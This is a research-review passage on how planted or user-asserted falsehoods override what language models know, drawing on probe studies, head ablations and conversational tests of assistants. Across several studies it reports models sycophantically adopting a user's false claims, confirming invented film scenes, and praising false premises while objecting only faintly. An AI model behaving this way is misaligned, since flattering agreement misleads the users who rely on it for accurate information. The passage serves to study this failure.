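In GPT-J, switching off late attention recovered nearly as much accuracy as switching off the late layers entirely, while switching off late feed-forward blocks recovered almost none. This matches the finding that attention contributes most to which answer wins in GPT-2. But even GPT-J recovered only a little over a third of the lost accuracy, and GPT-NeoX's gain was too small to distinguish from chance, so the correct answer can't simply be read out of the middle layers.

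Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to *false induction heads*, which attend to the wrong labels of similar earlier examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. They chose five such heads in GPT-J using only an artificial task about plants, sports and animals. On the 14 real datasets, removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones, while removing random heads hardly helped. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) found a smaller effect in newer models. Removing ten heads chosen on one task improved performance on another by an average of 3.80% when some examples were wrong.

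Wrong labels, unlike planted answers, never state an answer to the new question. The model has to infer a pattern from them, and following that pattern could count as learning the task correctly. For factual recall, most of the 31 models' preferences became readable at late layers, and the attribute lens succeeded at the subject in GPT-J. Both findings are consistent with the same explanation. None of these results shows that the model settled on the truth and then rejected it.

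### Directions that separate true from false

Another approach asks whether the model represents a statement as true, whatever it goes on to answer. Researchers collect hidden states for many true and many false statements and subtract one average from the other. The result is a *truth direction*, θ, which they can use as a probe on a new hidden state *x*:

θ = average of true statements − average of false statements

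probe's estimate that a statement is true = σ(θ · x)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If such a direction depended only on what the model learned in training, "The capital of England is London" would still score as true after a sentence naming Oslo.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 and OLMo models and school science questions in *Truth-value judgment in language models* to test whether earlier text moves a statement along these directions. In one example, the prompt first labels as correct the statements that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. It then presents June as the month when New York has its shortest days.

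In Llama 2 7B, a difference-of-averages probe gave the final statement an average probability of 0.49 on its own. The average rose to 0.71 after supporting statements and fell to 0.31 after contradicting ones. When the prompt described the same supporting statements as incorrect, the average was only 0.54. The researchers built the probe from prompts without any such statements, so its sensitivity to them didn't come from its training.

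Irrelevant text also changed the probe's estimate. An unrelated statement shifted it about 0.8 times as much as a relevant one did, and a string of random characters about 0.7 times as much. A shift after a planted answer could therefore come partly from the mere presence of extra text, much as entrainment and intrusion heads respond to words that make no relevant claim.

Schouten and colleagues also changed the hidden states in Llama 2 13B. Moving a premise towards "false" lowered the probe's estimate that conclusions following from it were true, by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests the model uses the direction to some extent when it relates one statement to another. But they measured the effect with the same probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

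In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far a truth direction turns when a passage comes before the statement. They told four instruction-trained models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to support or refute each statement, and subtracted the hidden state for the false reply from that for the true one. They did this with and without the passage and calculated the angle between the two resulting directions. An angle of 0° would mean the passage did not change the direction, and 90° would mean the two directions were unrelated.

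The angle was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle layers, and then levelled off or rose. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned consistently produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the models the angle for contradictory passages grew again in the later layers. That would fit a competition in the late layers, but the contradictory passages averaged 82 words and the others 51, so length may explain some of the difference. The models were also instructed to give each reply, so the angle doesn't indicate which one they would have given without that instruction.

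*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest changes. The researchers used yes-or-no questions to build a factuality probe for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones. It had apparently learned to detect the appropriate answer, which is usually the true one.

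The researchers therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to track the facts in either case. They then gave the model conversation scripts, including one in which an AI system makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. This probe also came to rate false answers as more factual on questions related to the conversation, but it stayed roughly stable on basic science questions. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented them as fiction.

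These experiments didn't test prompts with only one false sentence about a capital, which is a much smaller intervention than a long role-play. The model's representations of facts related to the surrounding text changed, while those of unrelated facts mostly didn't. A probe built from ordinary statements might therefore be least reliable on the fact that a prompt contradicts.

### What probes and head removal can establish

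As with the attribute lens, a probe can find information in a hidden state that the model doesn't use. If a probe's output changes after a false statement, the model may now represent the statement as true, or the probe's direction may no longer correspond to truth. A stronger test is to change the hidden state along that direction and see whether the answer changes. Adarsh and colleagues found that this reliably flipped their models' outputs. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the same change could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a result from one context may not hold in another.

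Removing a head can show that an answer depends on it, at least for the prompts tested, but not what the head does. Ortu et al. and Campregher et al. agree that L10H7 and L11H10 affect the answer, but only a test using a prompt with a true statement showed that these heads suppress copying in general.

The form of the intervention also matters, because setting a head's output to zero, reversing it or multiplying its attention can produce hidden states that never occur in normal use. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention of GPT-2's two heads by 100, the model gave the stored answer less than 1% of the time. Replacing a head's output with its average disturbs the model less, and comparing the effect with that of changing random heads helps rule out general damage. Even then, a negative result is weak evidence, because other heads may compensate for the missing one.

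Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. GPT-2 small, which provides the clearest case of two heads deciding between the answers, dates from 2019 and has 117 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-J. None of these studies altered individual heads to recover stored facts in a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, and the results at that size differed. Dotsinski and colleagues had little success with Llama 3.1 8B, but Li and colleagues reported large gains from their two-run method on a set of base models that included Llama 3 8B. Lampinen and colleagues studied a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, but they examined how it represents facts, not the heads that choose between answers. Researchers outside the companies that develop the leading assistants can't run either kind of test on those systems, because both require access to the network's hidden states.

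## Tests on assistants in conversation

Researchers can still test commercial assistants through conversation. In these tests, the false statement usually comes from a user, who may believe it and want the assistant to agree. An assistant that starts saying Oslo is England's capital might be copying a word from the text, as in the completion tests. It might also be deferring to the user, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Once the assistant has said "Oslo", that answer becomes part of the text and may make the assistant more likely to repeat it.

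Most tests on assistants don't separate these causes, so a high rate of false answers in conversation doesn't by itself show that assistants copy falsehoods the way base models do.

### Pressing a model until it changes its answer

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens after a model accepts a false correction. They started with 1,500 factual questions from four public datasets and, for each model, kept only those it answered correctly in both the original wording and a paraphrase. This left each of the eight small models in the main test with between 1.5% and 20.9% of the questions.

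A simulated user then named a plausible wrong answer in up to four messages. The user first contradicted the model, then claimed to be certain, then insisted, and finally cited a trusted reference. The researchers stopped as soon as the model stated the wrong answer, and saved the conversation. They then asked each follow-up question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that one question couldn't influence another.

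The table leaves out the smallest DeepSeek model, which passed the filter on only 22 questions. The last two columns cover only the cases in which the model had given the planted answer.

| Model | Questions kept | Gave the planted answer | Correct afterwards, same conversation | Correct afterwards, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
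| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 67 | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

Larger Qwen models gave the planted answer less often. On the 78 questions that all three Qwen models passed, the largest model's rate was 44.9 percentage points lower than the smallest's, so the trend isn't a result of each model having its own list of questions.

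These rates depend heavily on what the user says. The standard messages include orders such as "Update your answer accordingly" and "State the answer now", so some of the false answers may come from following instructions, as with "Repeat exactly". In a test with a single message, 12 other wordings had an average rate of false answers 13 to 29 points lower than the standard contradiction, depending on the model. When the user disagreed more tentatively ("I may be mistaken, but could the answer be...?"), Qwen 3.5 4B gave the planted answer three times and Llama 3.2 3B gave it 47 times.

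Models that change their answers equally often can also differ in how often they return to the correct one. The distilled DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3.2 3B both gave the planted answer more than 90% of the time. When the user asked them to set the earlier claims aside and answer from their own knowledge, DeepSeek returned to the correct answer every time, but Llama did so in 8% of cases.

In a new conversation, all the models usually answered correctly again, as expected, since their parameters had not changed. The researchers also compared the average log-probability per token of the correct and planted answers in 41 conversations where Llama 3.2 3B had changed its answer. The correct answer's average was 3.70 higher before the pressure, 4.16 lower when the model gave the planted answer, and 3.50 higher in a new conversation.

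A model's reported confidence was no use for spotting false answers. In this part of the study, Llama and Qwen 3.5 4B reported at least 80% confidence in 123 of their 124 false answers.

### Clearing the conversation

The wording of the final question also differed in the last two columns of the table, so they aren't a fair test of clearing the conversation. For a matched test, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj took 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had given the planted answer. They ended each one with the same request, which told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard any prior claims, and varied only the text before that request.

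| Text before the final question | Correct | Planted answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| Original question and the model's correct answer | 32 | 1 | 13 |
| Original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing | 41 | 0 | 5 |

The difference between 16 and 42 correct answers is much too large to be due to chance. But the model repeated the falsehood in only 17 of the 30 failures with the full conversation. In the other 13, it declined to answer or said something else.

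The second row is odd because the model did worse with its own correct answer in view than with nothing in view. The difference could be chance, or it could be a side effect of the final request to disregard prior claims, since the model's correct answer is one of those claims.

Removing the pressure made little difference to the other two models. Qwen 3.5 4B went from 27 to 30 correct answers out of 31 and DeepSeek-R1 8B from 30 to 33 out of 34, and neither change was statistically significant. The Llama figures aren't very stable. An earlier run with the full conversation produced 7 correct answers instead of 16, apparently because of differences in software and settings.

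Dutta, Patil and Bajaj also tested six larger models through online services, using 300 questions and the same kind of filter.

| Model | Gave the planted answer | Correct afterwards, same conversation | Correct afterwards, new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.5% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.0% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.0% | 15 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.0% | 11 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
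| Qwen 3.6 27B | 10.4% | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 21.6% | 27 of 27 | 24 of 27 |

These models resisted far better than the small ones, although the newer Qwen model did worse than its predecessor of the same size. Starting a new conversation did not generally help, with 75 correct answers out of 87 compared with 79 in the original conversation. There was little room for improvement because the models usually returned to the correct answer as soon as the user asked them to. This recovery may be fragile, since the models answered only 57 of the 87 correctly when the researchers reworded the question and put five unrelated exchanges before it.

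These low rates seem to conflict with the earlier finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 nearly always followed a single false sentence in a chat message. The tests used different models and questions, and they also introduced the false claim at different points. Here the model had already given the correct answer when the user disputed it, so the conversation contained both the correct answer and the false one. When a false sentence comes before the question, the conversation doesn't yet contain a correct answer, and the model may treat the sentence as information the user wants it to use.

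Clearing the conversation can also remove true information. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj tested an automatic rule on Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Whenever a model changed its answer, it had to answer the question twice more in new conversations, and the result was kept only if those two answers agreed. The rule cut persisting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. On a separate set of questions, where the user's correction was right, it also cut correct answers from 163 in 200 to none.

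The small models tended to accept corrections whether or not they were true. In 115 conversations where a model had accepted a false claim, a true correction without supporting evidence produced the right answer 108 times. When the user instead made a false claim but included a verified passage that contradicted it, the models answered correctly only 24 times.

### Mistakes in the assistant's own replies

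A false statement in a conversation can come from the user or from the assistant's own earlier replies. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) compared these two sources in *Pigeonholing*. In one condition, the user asked for help with a problem and suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the user asked the same question several times, and the researchers filled in the assistant's earlier replies with a wrong answer. The user neither accepted nor rejected those replies.

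One paper tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 problems about shapes. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared in the assistant's replies. On coding problems, the average drops were 45% and 36%. The paper summarises these results as drops of about 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding.

Nam and colleagues found that a wrong solution in the conversation makes a second attempt at a coding problem less likely to succeed. They used 50 problems that each model had failed on its first attempt, so the result doesn't show that the wrong solution displaced a right one that the model would reliably have given.

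Accuracy fell further when a mistake was repeated. In three open-weight models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, one wrong reply reduced accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 10 to 42%, and five reduced it by 24 to 62%. The models also became more likely to repeat the same mistake they had seen, which a general loss of accuracy wouldn't explain. On difficult science questions with four options, a model choosing at random among the three wrong ones would pick the wrong answer it had seen in a third of its errors. The table shows how often the models picked it.

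| Model | Two wrong replies | Five | Ten | One wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90% | 99% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 83% | 90% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 77% | 74% |

This resembles the effect of repeated false sentences on Pythia. The rise is more gradual, perhaps because the models work out an answer to each question and the planted option was chosen at random, so it might be implausible.

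Nam and colleagues also tried to remove the effect with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They added wrong suggestions and wrong earlier replies to the training questions. Compared with the same training without these additions, this improved accuracy by an average of 43% when the test conversation contained wrong earlier replies and 60% when the user suggested a wrong answer.

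These averages combine very different results. When the user made a wrong suggestion, Qwen2.5-3B scored 14% on a set of school science questions after ordinary training and 92% after training with errors. Qwen3-4B was already fairly robust on such questions, and adding errors to its training changed its scores little, sometimes lowering them slightly. Training with errors also didn't reliably help models correct their own mistakes over successive attempts. Because the main tests of the trained models contain only wrong suggestions, they can't show whether the models learned to judge suggestions or just to ignore them.

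Most of these tasks require reasoning or coding. Some of the multiple-choice questions depend on knowledge, but Nam and colleagues don't report those results separately, so the study is only indirect evidence about factual recall.

### False claims that a model can identify

Many assistants let a false claim pass even though they identify it as false when asked directly. To test this, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, asked five assistants to write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. In a separate step, each assistant labelled the statements as true or false. For films, the assistants labelled 92 to 99% of their own statements correctly, excluding those they said they didn't know. A user then told each assistant that its two false scenes were the user's favourites.

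For films, DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted the false scenes in 64.6% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 58.7%, GPT-5 in 13.3% and Grok 4 in 11.2%. Claude Opus 4 hardly ever accepted them. DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok each labelled 91 to 92% of the full set of film statements correctly, so knowledge of the films doesn't explain these differences. One of the researchers writes in Stuff that it isn't clear why some systems resist falsehoods better than others.

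The method doesn't require an answer key, so it is easy to repeat on new subjects. But some statements that a model wrote as false may have been true by accident, and accepting one of those would be correct.

GPT-5 accepted a vaguer falsehood more often. When the user asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference", GPT-5 confirmed for 46.1% of the films that such a scene existed, and for 67.9% after one follow-up message. The researchers estimate that only about 12% of the films contain such a reference. Unlike a false ending, an invented minor scene may not contradict anything the model has learned about the plot. In that case, there is no stored answer to override, and the model has to infer that the scene is absent.

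Language models are known to leave false premises uncorrected in routine tasks. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares requests of this kind with direct questions about the same claim. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements from academic subjects in five languages. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for relevant papers.

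Most models objected less often to the student and the professor than to a user who asked directly whether the statement was true. Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the responses to the student and professor contained some objection, but usually fewer than half of those called the statement wrong outright. The rest only hinted at a problem, for example by calling the statement an oversimplification. In 29.4% of responses, the model objected to the statement but also praised or confirmed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its responses.

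A study of 300 people tested whether a model's responses to false statements correct readers. Participants rated the accuracy of the statements before and after reading a response. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations reliably lowered the ratings. Even after an explicit refutation, participants rated the statement inaccurate in fewer than half of cases (46.7% for English speakers and 43.8% for German speakers). After a purely indirect objection, the figure was about 29% in both groups. Among Chinese speakers, only responses that affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly had a significant effect.

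These responses averaged nearly 47 lines, of which two or three contained the objection. A test that counts any objection as a success would therefore overstate how well an assistant protects users from an error.

### Reasoning and newer models

Several of these studies restricted the model's reasoning. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj switched it off where they could in the small models and kept it low or minimal in the larger ones. These results may underestimate how well models do when they check a claim at length before answering.

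Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models object to false claims. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, the Qwen 3.5 models objected to false claims almost as often in ordinary requests as in direct checks. More than 95% of their written reasoning contained the word "wait", which often came before a check of the user's claim. Making models begin their responses with "Wait a minute" increased objections to false statements. In English, it raised some models to the rate they reached when a user asked for a direct check, but it also led to some objections to true statements. In the film study, however, DeepSeek's reasoning model confirmed the nonexistent Hitler scene in 58.5% of films, compared with 44.9% for its ordinary chat model.

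Claude Opus 5 sometimes relied on unsupported text even with reasoning set to high effort. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked it for the colour code of an invented item, planted a wrong code in the conversation, and allowed it to abstain. The model never adopted a code that appeared only in its own earlier reply, but it adopted one from a tool's output in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test.

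In a third version, the user announced two records in advance and told Claude to inspect both. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the code came from a tool and in 60 of 60 when it came from ordinary text. In a separate test, Claude had a tool that could check the code. Claude used it in all 96 trials and made no errors.

Since the codes were invented, Claude had no stored answer to override, and it was arguably reasonable to use the only information available. The experiment concerns which text a model relies on when it has no other information. The effect of repeated mistakes in a model's own replies, which Nam and colleagues found in other models, didn't appear here, which is a reason to be cautious about it.

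Developers also publish results for their own models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model 80.0% for honesty about false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 95.4% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, the same as the best earlier Claude models. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy and hallucination were markedly lower in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. The problem may therefore be smaller in Sonnet 5 than *Pigeonholing* found in the earlier model. None of these scores measures how often a planted answer replaces a fact the model has just stated correctly.

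### Separating pressure from copying

The film study and the adoption rates in *Knowledge After Collapse* can't separate deference from copying, because every false answer comes from a user who endorses it. Some comparisons separate the two at least partly, by keeping the wrong answer in the conversation and varying how it is introduced.

One of them comes from Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*. Seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions after a user had argued for a wrong option with growing insistence and then asked the model to ignore that pressure. The main measure is how much probability the wrong option keeps:

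remaining effect = p(wrong option after the request) − p(wrong option with no pressure)

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shnaidman | User argues for the wrong option, or the text only mentions it | Remaining effect of 0.303, or 0.046 to 0.165 |
| Dutta, Patil and Bajaj | User asserts the falsehood, or quotes it as unverified | 70 or 13 planted answers in 167 conversations |
| Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, Llama 3.2 3B | User applies social pressure, or states the falsehood plainly | 37 or 26 false answers in 52 conversations |
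| Nam and colleagues, shape problems | User suggests the wrong answer, or the assistant's replies contain it | Accuracy falls by 39% or 37% |
| *Pushback in a Haystack* | User attributes the falsehood to a textbook, or to a friend | Fewer objections when the source is a textbook |

In the first row, a mere mention had about 15 to 54% of the effect of advocacy, so copying or priming could explain some of the result but probably not all. In the second row, both versions contain the wrong answer, but the models gave it far more often when the user asserted it. Most of that difference came from Llama. The comparison shows that the models respond to more than the presence of a word, but it doesn't isolate the effect of social pressure, because the quotations also carried a warning.

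The third row comes closer to isolating the effect of pressure. In Llama, adding pressure to a plain false statement seems to increase false answers, but the difference was no longer significant under the researchers' stricter scoring, and they found no such effect in Qwen or DeepSeek. The plain statement alone produced a false answer in half of the Llama conversations.

Another test is to withdraw the pressure. A model that gives a wrong answer only to please the user should return to the right one when the user says "I was wrong earlier". Shnaidman tested seven models on two sets of questions, and a retraction restored normal behaviour in only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored it in 11, and deleting the conversation restored it in all 14. The last result was almost guaranteed, because deletion leaves nearly the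 same prompt as the one without pressure.

The figure of 2 in 14 may understate how useful retraction is, because a model had to come very close to its original behaviour on five measures at once. For example, on one set of questions, pressure raised the probability of the wrong option in Qwen2.5-14B from 0.076 to 0.933, and a simple request to ignore the pressure lowered it to 0.113. That removed about 96% of the increase but still missed the threshold. In Mistral 7B, on the other set, the request removed only about 20%.

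The effect that remains after the user has withdrawn the claim is hard to attribute to deference. It could come from copying the user's words or from the model's own wrong replies, which also stay in the conversation. Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't distinguish these. But when the options were shuffled, the models favoured the wrong answer under its new letter rather than the letter the user had argued for, which rules out the simplest kind of copying.

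The edited Llama conversations suggest that the model's own false replies contribute to its later errors. In the earlier run, which produced 7 correct answers out of 46, replacing the user's last message with neutral text raised the number only to 9. Deleting both that message and the model's false reply raised it to 20. But in a separate test on 167 conversations, it made little difference whether the model's reply gave the wrong answer as its own or quoted it as unverified. That would fit copying better than commitment to an earlier position.

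A better test would use a prompt for which copying and deference predict different answers. If a user writes "My friend keeps saying that the capital of England is Oslo, but I think he's wrong", copying should make "Oslo" more likely, while deference should favour "London". Repeating the friend's claim several times would then show whether repetition still makes an assistant more likely to answer "Oslo" when the user disagrees with the claim.
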